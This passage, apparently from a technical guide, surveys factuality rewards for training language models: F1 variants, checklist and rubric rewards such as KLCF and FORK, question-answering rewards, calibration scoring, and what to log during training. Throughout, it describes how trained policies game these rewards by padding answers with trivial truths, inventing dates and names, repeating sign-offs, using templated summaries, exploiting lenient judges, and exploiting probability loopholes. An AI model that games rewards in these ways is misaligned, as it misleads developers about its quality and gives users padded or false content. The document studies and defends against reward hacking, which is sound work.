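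Nobody designed that review as an attack. Yan and colleagues trace it to the many hotel reviews in the translation data, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. Training on BARTScore led another model to repeat "Mallorca!". Training on COMET did not cause this collapse, so the outcome depends on the metric. These are translation metrics, but the judge that accepted "Solution" failed in the same way, and Pham and colleagues' policy ended up producing "A song was released" when trained on a faithfulness reward.

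A policy won't find every weakness, though, because it can only learn from responses it samples. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied this with a judge built to accept any answer outside the required box. In one run, the policy began exploiting the judge at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In another, the researchers had not primed the policy to write such answers. Only 5 of its 76,800 samples had that form, and it never exploited the judge.

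How often the starting model produces a pattern therefore matters as much as how well the pattern scores. If a certain kind of filler appears in 1% of responses, a sample of 64 has about a 47% chance of containing it, so best-of-n selection should reveal it after a few prompts. If the filler appears once in 10,000 responses, that chance falls to 0.6%, but a training run of 76,800 samples will still contain it about eight times. Best-of-n can easily miss an exploit that training has several chances to reinforce, so it is worth writing some attacks by hand, even if they look unnatural.

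## Adding coverage and necessity to the reward

Developers usually change what a factuality reward counts by combining precision with some form of recall in an F1 score. But they define recall in different ways, and under one common definition, padding raises the reward more than it does under precision alone.

### One response, three kinds of F1

Suppose a question calls for 20 facts. A response makes 10 claims, of which 6 are supported, and all 6 are among the wanted facts. We can score it in three ways:

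- *F1@K*, the final score in VeriScore, uses precision S/T and recall S/K, so any supported claim counts toward recall.
- *List F1* measures recall against a list of the wanted facts and keeps S/T as precision.
- *Strict F1* uses the same list for recall, and its precision counts only claims that are both true and needed.

With K = 20, the original response scores 0.40 under each. The table shows what happens when the model changes it.

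| Version of the response | F1@K | List F1 | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ten trivial truths added | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Four unsupported claims removed | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Four more wanted facts added, all correct | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Only one wanted fact kept | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

All three scores discourage the model from shrinking its answer to a single safe fact, but they treat padding differently. Adding ten trivial truths doubles F1@K, because precision and recall both rise to 16/20. List F1 rises only a little, because precision rises to 16/20 but recall stays at 6/20. Strict F1 falls, because it counts the additions as unneeded, which lowers precision to 6/20.

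More padding widens the difference. Fourteen trivial claims bring F1@K to 0.91, and it approaches 1 as the model adds more. Padding cannot raise list F1 above 0.46, the score the model would get by deleting its four mistakes.

F1 scores also make guessing more attractive. As long as S is no larger than K, F1@K simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim with probability p of being supported therefore raises the expected score when

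p > S/(T + K),

which is half the current F1@K. For the original response, the bar is 0.20, whereas under plain precision it was 0.60. A model that is 25% sure of a date should leave it out if the reward is precision and include it if the reward is F1@K. The same bar applies to strict F1, except that p is then the probability that the claim is both true and needed. For a trivial claim, this probability is zero.

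### A target number of claims

In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) used F1@K to decide which responses a model should imitate. They set K to 100 and labeled a response good if its F1@100 was above 0.75 and bad otherwise. Even a response with no errors needs more than 60 supported claims to pass this threshold. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, resembles DPO but needs only a good or bad label for each response. A second loss applied the same method to individual sentences, counting a sentence as good only if every claim in it was supported. After each of three rounds, Huang and Chen sampled new responses from the updated model and scored them.

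For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5. Precision rose only slightly, from 77.4% to 79.6%, while the number of claims per response doubled from 66.8 to 135.1. By these averages, supported claims rose from about 52 to 108, just past the target of 100. Unsupported claims nearly doubled, from about 15 to 28, as expected from a reward that encourages guesses even at low confidence.

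The added claims may well have been useful. The trained model's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to general questions, rose from 4.41 to 5.70 out of 10. But Huang and Chen mixed ordinary preference data into the training, which probably accounts for some of the gain. When they left that data out in a test with one round of training, the model often repeated itself, which the factuality labels did not directly discourage. Its precision and F1@100 both ended lower than they started.

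The gain has been hard to reproduce in full. Amatya and colleagues compared the released version of Llama-3-8B with the model it started from and found that F1@100 had improved by 2.7 points. The released model made about two more supported claims and three fewer unsupported ones, while the total stayed near 46, so it had become more accurate without padding. When they retrained Gemma-2B themselves without the preference data, its score fell by 2.6 points.

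Huang and Chen's printed formula for recall divides the number of all claims, supported or not, by K. Their published scores fit a version that counts only supported claims, so the printed formula is probably a mistake. A developer who copied it into a reward would give the model credit for unsupported claims.

### Invented details

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a training environment with that flaw. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward added up three scores, each between 0 and 1. Correctness was the share of claims that the person's Wikipedia article supported. Detail was the number of extracted claims, including false ones, divided by 15 and capped at 1. Quality was a language model's rating of the paragraph. They also added a penalty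 for very simple prose after the model learned to write extremely simplistic statements.

They trained ten models with equal weights and ten with the weight of detail doubled. The table gives the average scores on test prompts.

| | Before training | Equal weights | Detail doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

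With detail doubled, the models wrote at least 14 claims per paragraph, but only one or two were supported. They padded biographies with exact dates, year ranges, award years and names of institutions in parentheses. They also wrote "e.g." followed by lists of programs or doctrines that didn't exist. Many of the false statements were based on something real in the person's life but got the dates, names or places wrong.

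Equal weights don't remove the incentive to invent details, though Wong and colleagues attribute the problem to the doubled weight on detail. Weighted equally, the inventive models' three scores total 1.46, while the models trained with equal weights reached only 1.40. Those models would have earned more by inventing details too, but apparently hadn't learned to do so within the 200 training steps.

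A detail term that counts only supported claims doesn't directly reward falsehoods. Chen and colleagues used a logarithmic term of this kind, and their models added true but less relevant statements instead. A detail term thus encourages whatever kind of claim is easiest to produce among those it counts. To change that, a reward needs some record of what the response should contain.

### Recall against a list

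Medical notes are a convenient case because everything in a note should come from one conversation. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to turn conversations between doctors and patients into notes. Before training, they used GPT-4o to extract a list of short claims from each conversation and stored the lists for reuse. During training, the model wrote three notes per conversation. Recall was the share of listed claims that the note entailed, precision was the share of the note's own claims that the conversation entailed, and the reward was ten times their F1. This is list F1, with the conversation as the source of both the list and the evidence.

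On test conversations, precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%. On ACI-Bench, a set of conversations from outside the training data, precision rose by 2.2 points and recall by 4.4. The same evaluator produced the training reward and these scores, so Jhaveri and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare notes the model wrote before and after training. GPT-5 judged the trained model's notes better on completeness and brevity, and the two sets almost equal on factuality. It also found fewer omissions and hallucinated statements in the trained model's notes.

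Padding would raise F1 only slightly in this setting. At the trained model's precision and recall, an unlimited supply of trivial truths would raise it from 0.78 to at most 0.82, while covering another 5% of the listed claims would raise it to 0.81. Guessing is a greater concern, because a claim about a wanted fact would raise F1 even if it had only a 40% chance of being right. F1 treats wrong and missing claims about equally, but a wrong dose in a medical note can do more harm than a missing one.

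Jhaveri and colleagues also tried setting the reward to zero for any note with an F1 below 0.6. This version reached similar scores after two passes through the data instead of three. But if all three notes for a conversation fall below the threshold, they all get the same reward of zero and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore suits a model that usually scores above the threshold before training, as this one did with an average F1 of 0.73.

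### Building the list from the model's own knowledge

Open-ended questions have no conversation to draw on. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (KLCF) builds its checklists from what the starting model already knows. For each question:

1. The starting model writes eight answers.
2. A smaller model extracts their claims.
3. A larger model checks each claim against Wikipedia and keeps the supported ones.
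4. A language model removes duplicates and unimportant facts.

For Qwen2.5-14B, this reduced an average of 38 true claims per question to a checklist of 11.

During training, the recall reward is the share of checklist facts that are consistent with the response. The precision reward is the number of consistent facts divided by the number that are either consistent or contradicted. Neither reward covers claims about things outside the checklist, so KLCF adds a truthfulness model that estimates whether a claim is true from the claim alone. The third reward is this model's average score over all the claims in the response. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, the model was 83% accurate.

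The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B trained with different parts of this reward. Recall is S/K with K = 64, so it counts supported claims whether or not they are on a checklist. Win rates are against the starting model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Factory-Hard is the set of difficult prompts that Chen and colleagues also used.

| Factuality reward | LongFact recall (%) | LongFact precision (%) | LongFact win rate (%) | Factory-Hard win rate (%) |
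|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.4 | 68.5 | – | – |
| Checklist only | 72.9 | 67.2 | 95.0 | 81.5 |
| Truthfulness only | 63.3 | 79.3 | 36.8 | 15.3 |
| Both | 77.6 | 70.4 | 94.6 | 65.5 |

The truthfulness reward alone gave the highest precision and by far the lowest win rates. This is the familiar trade-off between the two, since the reward is a version of factual precision with estimated labels. The checklist alone produced answers that won often but were slightly less accurate than before. The win rates call for some caution because the starting model had no chat training, the reward also included a preference model's score, and the judge's verdicts were not corrected for length.

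Another comparison tests the checklist against a simple count of claims. Starting from a reasoning model of the same size, the researchers trained one version on FActScore plus the number of claims and another with KLCF. On LongFact, the counting version's F1@64 was 68.5% and KLCF's was 69.2%, but KLCF had a higher win rate, at 79.3% against 70.3%. On Factory-Hard, the counting version had a slightly higher F1@64, and KLCF again had the higher win rate. These results are consistent with the checklist leading to more relevant facts, although the study didn't measure relevance directly.

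KLCF only partly fixes the problem, because trivial truths still raise the average truthfulness score. If the truthfulness model labels every claim correctly, adding ten trivial truths to the response with 6 supported claims out of 10 raises its average from 0.6 to 0.8. With KLCF's preferred weight of one half on this term, the reward rises by 0.10, while covering one more fact on an 11-item checklist adds only about 0.02 through recall. A length penalty limits these additions, but it applies only above 850 tokens, and the trained model's responses settled at around 700.

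The trained model's answer to "Who is lawyer Amal Clooney?", printed in the paper, shows this mixture. The untrained chat model gets her birth date, college and law school wrong, and the trained model gets all three right. But the trained model's answer is several times as long and includes an "Impact and Legacy" section and a remark that her work continues to inspire advocates worldwide.

### From coverage alone to FORK

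Some developers have made the opposite mistake of rewarding coverage without precision. They write a *rubric* for each prompt, a set of weighted criteria such as "mentions that antihistamines can cause drowsiness", and reward the model for the weighted share its response meets. *Eat Your Precision* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on 12,519 medical prompts. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the responses became almost four times as long, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the starting model's in 3.1% of comparisons.

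One of these responses answers a question about coughs and allergies, signs off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then adds another note. It signs off and restarts several more times, listing the same medicines each time. Each restart is another chance to meet a criterion, and a coverage reward does not penalize the repetition.

The paper's remedy, FORK, is a form of strict F1 that works on sentences. A language model, the grader, first splits the response into units of about one sentence and discards greetings and headings. For each criterion that the response meets, the grader identifies the units that help to meet it. Each criterion has one credit, which those units share equally. If mⱼᵢ is 1 when unit i helps to meet criterion j and 0 otherwise, and Kⱼ is the number of units that help with criterion j, then unit i receives

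cᵢ = Σⱼ mⱼᵢ/Kⱼ,

where the sum covers the criteria that at least one unit helps to meet. The grader then looks at all the credits and chooses a threshold τ for the response. A unit is necessary if its credit is at least τ.

Suppose a rubric for the ferry article asks for four things: that the service has stopped, the cause, the length of the repairs and the free bus. A response has four sentences:

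| Sentence | Criteria it helps to meet | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry has stopped because of cracks in its hull | stopped (shared), cause | 1.5 |
| There is no ferry service at present | stopped (shared) | 0.5 |
| Repairs will take six weeks | length of repairs | 1 |
| The ferry carries passengers | none | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.75, two of the four sentences are necessary. Both are correct, so precision is 0.50. The response meets three of the four criteria, so if all have equal weight, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.60. Dropping the repeated sentence and the trivial one would raise precision to 1 and F1 to 0.86.

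The factual check is separate. The grader marks each unit as correct or incorrect, and a single false claim makes the whole unit incorrect. Precision P is the share of units that are both necessary and correct, recall R is the weighted share of criteria met, and the reward is

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

With β = 1, this is ordinary F1, and a larger β gives recall more weight. A simple average of P and R worked less well, because the model made up for low recall with high precision. Its recall ended at 26.2%, compared with 32.5% with F1.

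### What FORK achieved

GPT-5.4 evaluated the models on medical test prompts. Length is relative to the starting model, and FORK is the version with β = 1.

| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Length | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 1.0 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Coverage, criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 3.6 | 10.6 |
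| Overall preference of a judge | 27.5 | 47.5 | 1.5 | 65.4 |
| F1, necessity judged directly | 33.8 | 47.7 | 1.8 | 44.0 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 1.5 | 68.0 |

The best coverage reward won 10.6% of comparisons, and FORK won 68.0%. FORK's responses were 2.6 times shorter than those from the plain coverage reward, but recall was about three points lower. With β = 1.25, recall was 35.8%, the same as with plain coverage, and precision was 49.0%. On science prompts, where coverage had done less damage, FORK raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5%.

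Adding two general criteria to the rubric, that every part of the response be necessary and that every claim be correct, barely helped, and the win rate was 4.3%. The two criteria are part of a long list, so a model can fail both and still get most of the reward. FORK instead multiplies recall by precision, so low precision reduces the whole reward.

The benefits of the credit system are less certain. In one test, the researchers took 40 responses and deleted units in order, starting with those FORK marked as unnecessary. Recall barely changed until 40% of the units were gone, whereas it fell steadily when the researchers asked the grader directly which units were necessary. This supports using the credits to measure necessity. In training, their advantage in win rate may depend on the criteria in the judge's prompt. With one prompt, the credits had a win rate of 68.0%, against 44.0% for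 direct judgments, but with another, the rates were 84.8% and 84.6%.

A plain preference reward also comes close to FORK in win rate, so much of the recovery doesn't require credits or rubrics. But its recall is five points lower, so it covers less.

FORK improved on the starting model in completeness and safety, but not in factual correctness. On a seven-point scale, GPT-5.4 rated the factual correctness of the starting model's answers at 4.90, compared with 3.77 after training with the coverage reward and 4.81 after training with FORK. The factual check relies on the judgment of a language model with 35 billion parameters, without retrieved evidence, so it may miss obscure errors that a search would catch.

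A policy might also game the credits. Precision counts units regardless of length, so a long sentence that meets three criteria and includes a trivial remark is penalized no more than a short one. Packing claims into fewer sentences would raise the credit per unit, though one mistake would then invalidate more claims. Conversely, a criterion that asks for five symptoms may need five sentences, each earning a fifth of a credit. Whether those sentences count as necessary depends on the threshold, which the grader chooses anew for every response.

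### Who supplies the list?

Every reward that checks for wanted facts depends on a choice of which facts readers want, and in these projects language models made the selection. GPT-4o selected the claims for the medical notes, and several models together wrote FORK's rubrics. KLCF's lists contain only what the starting model stated across eight attempts.

Drawing the list from the policy's own verified knowledge helps factuality, because the list then contains mostly facts the policy can get right. A list written by a stronger model may include facts the policy doesn't know, and the low bar for guesses then encourages the policy to make them up. But a list drawn from the policy's own knowledge leaves out important facts that the starting model never mentioned or that Wikipedia doesn't confirm.

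The computation needed during training depends on how much work the developer can do in advance. Preparing KLCF's checklists and models took about 20 hours on four H100 processors. Each training step then took 212 seconds instead of the 1,141 needed with FActScore, so the time saved exceeds the preparation time after about 78 steps. Jhaveri and colleagues also stored their lists, but GPT-4o still had to extract the claims from every new note. FORK leaves the most work for training, since the grader must split each response, check the criteria, match them to units, set a threshold and judge correctness.

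Rubrics also tend to focus on what a response should include. About 90% of the criteria in FORK's training data require something to be present, and fewer than 9% require something to be absent. The coverage reward raised the share of "present" criteria that the model met by 15 points but lowered the share of "absent" criteria it met by 3 points. FORK, with β = 1.25, improved both, because unneeded material lowers precision even when no criterion requires its absence.

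Gaps in the list matter most for strict precision. In the earlier example, the response has six correct, wanted facts and four mistakes. If the list contains only half of what readers want, including three of those six facts, list F1 is still 0.40, and deleting the three unlisted facts would lower it to 0.35. Strict F1 is 0.30, and the same deletion would raise it to 0.35, so the rule that stops padding would train the model to remove useful information. KLCF reports a milder problem with incomplete lists. Applying the truthfulness model only to claims outside the checklist lowered most scores slightly, which the paper attributes to valid facts missing from the checklist.

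One compromise is partial credit. *Eat Your Precision* mentions a method for video captions that gives reduced credit for details that the video supports but the list lacks. If such a claim is worth half a claim in precision, ten trivial truths lower the score in the original example from 0.40 to 0.39. With the incomplete list, deleting the three useful facts lowers the score from 0.36 to 0.35. Neither exploit raises the score any longer, but the margins are small, and adding a half-credit claim still raises precision whenever precision is below one half. Weighting each claim by how informative it is, as Core does, could separate the trivial truths from the useful facts that the list lacks.

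Before choosing a rule, developers can estimate how many claims the list is missing by having people mark the claims a reader would want in a few dozen good responses, then checking those claims against the list. If few are missing, strict precision is the safer choice. If many are, it would be better to extend the list first, or to accept some padding and use list F1.

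## Rewards based on the questions a text can answer

A developer can also turn the wanted facts into questions and test whether a model can answer them from the response. For summaries, question-answering (QA) rewards use two kinds of question. Faithfulness questions are written from the summary, and a model should find the same answers in the source. Coverage questions are written from the source to test whether a model can answer them using the summary.

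QAGS, the metric of Wang and colleagues, asks faithfulness questions. It gave the ferry summary about 0.83 on three questions, with half credit for "six months". Coverage questions start from the article instead:

| Question | Answer from the article | Answer from the summary | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the ferry stop running? | 3 March | none | 0 |
| What did inspectors find in the hull? | cracks | cracks | 1 |
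| How long will repairs take? | six weeks | six months | 0.5 |
| What will carry passengers until then? | a free bus | none | 0 |

The average is 0.38, mostly because the summary leaves out the date and the bus. If the summary said only "The ferry has stopped running", its faithfulness score would rise to 1 and its coverage score would fall to 0. Copying the entire article gets the maximum score on both, so a reward that combines them still needs a length limit.

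### How a policy games faithfulness questions

The policy writes the text that the questions are generated from, so it can influence which questions are asked. Deleting the sentence about repairs removes the only question that the ferry summary gets wrong. Adding "The ferry carries passengers" and "The ferry serves Tarn Island" instead produces two more questions with matching answers and raises the score from 0.83 to 0.90. The score is an average, so easy questions dilute a mistake just as trivial claims do in factual precision.

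Copying raises the score because the metric compares the words of the answers. If the summary gives the repair time as "a month and a half", the answer gets a score of 0 because it shares no words with "six weeks", although it means nearly the same. A summary that copies "six weeks" scores 1. Metrics that compare meanings instead of words reduce this problem.

Vague wording is less effective here than against an entailment checker. "Repairs will take some time" follows from the article, but "some time" doesn't match "six weeks" if one of the metric's questions is how long the repairs will take. A policy would score better by leaving out the duration.

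### Finding the mistake

A QA metric checks one phrase at a time, so it ought to show where a summary is wrong. Roit and colleagues mention this as a possible advantage over their entailment reward, since training could then penalize only the incorrect words. But a QA reward is slower, because it has to generate questions and answer them from both the summary and its source, while an entailment reward needs one pass through a model.

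*Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) tested whether the advantage is real. It applied two metrics, QuestEval and QAFactEval, to news summaries in which annotators had marked which words were wrong. Like QAGS, both metrics generate questions whose answers are names and noun phrases in the summary. Both metrics discard questions that the QA model can't answer correctly from the summary itself.

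Both metrics were less accurate at locating errors than a trivial baseline that marks a word as wrong if it doesn't appear in the article, even on a dataset where they judged whole summaries better than the baseline did.

The main cause is that a question can repeat an error from the summary. To check "repairs" in the ferry summary, a metric might generate the question "What will take six months?" The article has no answer, so the metric marks "repairs" as wrong, although the mistake is in "six months". On CNN/Daily Mail, QAFactEval accepted 93% of the accurate phrases when the question repeated no error from the summary, but only 65% when it repeated something that the article doesn't mention.

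Better question writing doesn't seem to solve this. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of various lengths for 150 summaries. Longer questions inherited more errors from the summaries, while short ones could be ambiguous, such as "Where was there heavy rain?" when the article names several places. The human-written questions, whether short, medium or long, located errors no better than the automatic ones. Kamoi and colleagues recommend entailment-based methods instead, and note that a long question containing nearly the whole sentence is a weak form of entailment check.

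This matters less for a reward that scores the whole summary, because it only affects summaries that already contain an error. But it does change the size of the penalty, since one wrong detail can remove the credit for several correct phrases in the same sentence. A policy might therefore learn to put doubtful details in short sentences of their own. About a quarter of the wrong words in the test data were outside names and noun phrases, in parts of the text that neither metric takes answers from.

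### Early training with QA rewards

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) trained a summarization model with a reward based on coverage questions. They blanked out names in the article and had a QA model try to recover each name from the summary. One score measured the word overlap between the QA model's answer and the right one, and another was the probability the QA model gave to the right answer. The reward combined both scores with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, using weights fitted to human ratings. Half of the training loss still came from imitating reference summaries.

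Three people then rated summaries of 50 news articles on a ten-point scale.

| Training | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Combined reward | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Combined reward, with extra QA training on the test articles | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human-written summaries | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The extra training in the fourth row used the test articles but not their reference summaries, so a developer could do the same with new articles. Relevance rose by a full point over imitation, with little loss of readability. But the raters did not check faithfulness, and the reward included no questions about it, so the summaries could have become less accurate.

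*Using Question Answering Rewards to Improve Abstractive Summarization* (Gunasekara, Feigenblat and colleagues, 2021) used both kinds of question but compared the generated summary with the reference summary, not with the source. Reviewers then compared summaries from the trained version of BART and the original model on 30 XSum articles. They judged the trained version's summary more consistent with the article in 15 cases and the original's in 1, with no clear winner in the rest. On 30 conversations, the count was 16 to 6.

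These gains came from very few questions. Gunasekara and colleagues generated one question per sentence and discarded those with answers longer than five words, which left an average of 1.4 questions per summary on XSum and 2.5 on the conversations. Most of a summary's content therefore had no direct effect on its reward. The comparison with references also penalizes a model for omitting an unsupported detail that the reference includes, and XSum references often include such details.

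*Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering* (Nan and colleagues, 2021) introduced QUALS, a metric that checks a summary against its source article. QUALS saves time by generating questions and answers together from the summary. It then calculates how probable the same pairs are given the article. If a pair is much less probable given the article than given the summary, the summary has probably added something that isn't in the article.

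Nan and colleagues used QUALS in contrastive training, which teaches the model to favor better summaries over worse ones. QUALS doesn't need reference summaries, but Roit and colleagues note that its designers found comparisons with references essential for stable training. All three projects relied on human-written summaries in some way, so none shows that a policy can be trained safely on QA scores alone.

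### Captions and notes

Recent work applies coverage questions to sources other than text. In *CapRL* (2025), a model writes a caption for an image, and a language model that can't see the image answers multiple-choice questions from the caption. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes the questions in advance. The reward is the language model's average accuracy on a sample of these questions, and the training algorithm is GRPO. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video.

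Multiple-choice answers avoid the problem of matching words, since the program only has to check which option the language model picked. But the reward measures only coverage, so it doesn't penalize a caption for describing a dog that isn't in the picture if no question is about dogs.

*AWM* (2026) applies a similar test to the notes an agent keeps while reading a long document. The agent gets a higher reward if its final notes are enough to answer the question. A run with a correct final answer always ranks above a run with a wrong one, however good the notes are. Since GRPO depends on this ranking, an agent can't make up for a wrong answer by writing notes that the checker scores highly.

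### Filling in the blanks

Instead of asking whether each statement is true, a reward can measure how much the text helps a reader. Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, trained a summarizer in this way without any example summaries:

1. A program picks the 15 most distinctive words in an article, those that are frequent in it but rare elsewhere, and blanks out every occurrence.
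2. A model based on BERT reads the summary and the blanked article and guesses the missing words.
3. The same model guesses again with an empty summary.
4. The coverage score is the share of correct guesses with the summary minus the share without it.

Readers can guess many of the words from context, so the score subtracts the accuracy reached with an empty summary. A text that gives no help therefore scores 0, even if it is true. In news articles, the model correctly filled 33% of the blanks with an empty summary and 73% with a human-written CNN/Daily Mail summary, which gives that summary a score of 0.39.

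This score also depends less on copying than an entailment score does. The first 46 words of an article, copied exactly, scored 0.32, lower than human-written summaries of the same average length. Longer texts score higher, so Laban and colleagues trained separate models with limits of 10, 24 and 46 words.

The training also rewarded fluent language, and the blank-filling and fluency models were kept fixed because models that learned together might "coordinate and cheat". The summarizer still found exploits, such as repeating phrases. In one case, it wrote every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z", with distinctive words from the article as X, Y and Z. The names helped to fill the blanks even when the article described no conversation.

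Laban and colleagues responded with a fixed penalty for each such habit. For example, a summary lost points if the same word had appeared in the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries. Only 2.5% of the final model's summaries triggered this penalty. Inaccuracy was a more persistent problem. One of the researchers, who didn't know which system had written each summary, found false information in 24% of 200 summaries, compared with 11% for an older system that mostly copied. A false statement can lower the score by leading the blank-filling model to guess a word wrongly, but the model guesses many words wrongly anyway, and a confident wrong guess counts the same as a hesitant one.

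### Rewarding better forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward that heavily penalizes confident errors. A reader gets a question and the model's text, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward is log f, where f is the probability the reader gave the correct answer.

The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probabilities. Here the questions come from outside the model, so it can't raise its score by choosing easy claims, and it has to convey its confidence to someone else.

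Suppose the reader must forecast whether the ferry repairs will take six days, six weeks, six months or six years. Before reading anything, they give each answer 25%. The gain in the table is the natural logarithm of the new probability of the correct answer, six weeks, minus the natural logarithm of its old probability. The forecasts are invented.

| Text | Probability of six weeks after reading | Gain |
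|---|---|---|
| Repairs may take some time | 0.25 | 0 |
| Repairs will probably take six weeks | 0.70 | 1.03 |
| Repairs will take six weeks | 0.97 | 1.36 |
| Repairs will probably take six months | 0.10 | −0.92 |
| Repairs will take six months | 0.01 | −3.22 |

Factual precision gives full marks to both "some time" and "six weeks". A reward based on the questions a text can answer gives nothing for "some time", because that phrase doesn't change the forecast. It also gives nothing for rewording a fact the reader already knows or for adding an irrelevant one, such as a fact about shipyards.

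The model's best answer depends on its confidence. Suppose it assigns 70% probability to six weeks and divides the rest equally among the other answers. "Probably six weeks" has an expected gain of 0.45. Stating six weeks as a certainty has an expected gain of −0.02, slightly worse than an uninformative answer. If the model's probabilities are right and the reader understands them, a forecast that reports them accurately never has a negative expected gain.

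Subtracting the old forecast makes the zero point easy to see, but it doesn't change which text gets the highest reward, because the old forecast is the same for every response. Band and colleagues use log f without the subtraction.

### Training with a simulated reader

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. A language model turned each question into a broader request for a paragraph. To teach Llama to express doubt, they sampled many paragraphs for each request, had another model summarize them with confidence levels based on how often each claim appeared, and fine-tuned Llama on these summaries. They then used reinforcement learning with the forecast reward.

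Human readers would have been too slow, so two smaller components replaced them in training. One extracted the possible answers from the paragraph, and the other assigned a probability to each. Any answer the paragraph didn't mention got a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a vacuous paragraph scores far worse than neutral, which gives the model a strong incentive to name some plausible answers.

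The probabilities didn't automatically add up to 100%, which created a loophole. If a paragraph led the simulated reader to give three rival answers 90% each, it would earn nearly the maximum reward whichever answer was right. Band and colleagues closed the loophole by subtracting a penalty proportional to the gap between the total and 100%. They also used a KL penalty to keep the policy from exploiting the simulated reader's other mistakes.

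The baseline was a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning to include the correct answer, with no reward for expressing doubt. Compared with readers of the baseline's paragraphs, readers of the new model's paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right, and their accuracy was equal or higher. This held for human readers on TriviaQA and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions, so the improvement was not just a result of the model exploiting quirks of the reader used in training.

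The biographies are harder to interpret. Even before reinforcement learning, a larger share of claims were correct from the model that had learned to express doubt than from the model trained for factuality. Band and colleagues attribute this to the first model making more claims that are less precise but still correct. In a printed biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the trained model attaches probabilities to the details of his career and uses "I am certain" only for the statement that he has had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars.

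Such a sentence neither raises nor lowers the reward if no trivia question depends on it. Removing it would require a length limit, like the one in the Summary Loop, or a penalty for each sentence.

### What a policy can still exploit

The choice of questions determines which facts affect the reward. If the questions blank out names, as Scialom and colleagues' did, a policy can raise its reward by packing names into the summary. Invented details go unpenalized if no question covers them. A separate faithfulness check can cover the rest of the text, and Laban and colleagues suggest adding one to the Summary Loop. The forecast or coverage term would then limit the gain from omitting facts, but padding would still raise the score on a check based on factual precision.

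A simulated reader may also know the answer already. If it gives six weeks a 97% chance before reading, an accurate summary can hardly improve its forecast. It may also ignore a summary that wrongly says six months, in which case the reward doesn't penalize the error. Band and colleagues told their simulated readers to disregard what they knew, but an instruction may not be enough, since Ramprasad and Wallace found that a language-model judge sometimes relied on its own knowledge over the source. A developer can test a reader with a blank text, which should leave it unsure, and with texts that contain altered facts, which its forecasts should follow.

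The risk is greatest when the policy sees the question in advance. In *Visionary-R1* (2025), a model describes an image before answering a question about it, and the description earns a reward if a language model can answer the question from it. The instructions ask for a detailed description, but if the question is about a frisbee's color, "The frisbee is red" alone would earn the same caption reward. *CapRL* gives the questions only to the model that reads the caption, and Band and colleagues' policy sees only the broader request.

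A policy can learn what kind of question usually comes up even when the questions are hidden from it. After thousands of updates, it might fill captions with colors and counts, or paragraphs with trivia. To check for this, a developer can get new questions from people or a different question-writing model, and use them to score responses from the starting and trained models. If the improvement is much smaller on the new questions than on the old ones, the policy has learned to write for the old ones.

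## Watching the training run and checking the trained model

A policy in training tries far more responses than a developer can write by hand, so it can find exploits that even a careful set of attacks misses. Because these exploits raise the reward, the developer can't detect them from the reward alone and has to track other quantities during the run to decide when to stop.

### What to log

A claim-level reward already counts the supported claims (S) and the unsupported ones (T − S). These counts should be logged separately, because precision alone doesn't show which of them changed. For example, a response with six supported claims and four unsupported ones has a precision of 0.60. Removing two unsupported claims raises it to 0.75, but so does cutting the response to three supported claims and one unsupported one.

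| Quantity | Warning sign while the reward rises | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims per response | falls | correct facts left out |
| Unsupported claims per response | stays level while precision rises | safe claims diluting the mistakes |
| Density | rises | copying |
| Relevant share of supported claims | falls | filler |
| Refusals and answers without claims | rise | a reward that favors declining |
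| Win rate from a judge not used in training | falls | any of these, or a new exploit |

The claim counts and density take almost no extra compute. Relevance labels and win rates need more model calls, so it makes sense to compute them every 50 or 100 steps, on a fixed set of prompts that the policy doesn't train on. Near 50%, a win rate from n prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 98/√n percentage points, or 6 points for 250 prompts and 3 for 1,000. A single reading of 46% may therefore be noise, and a steady decline on the same prompts over several checkpoints is better evidence of a real drop.

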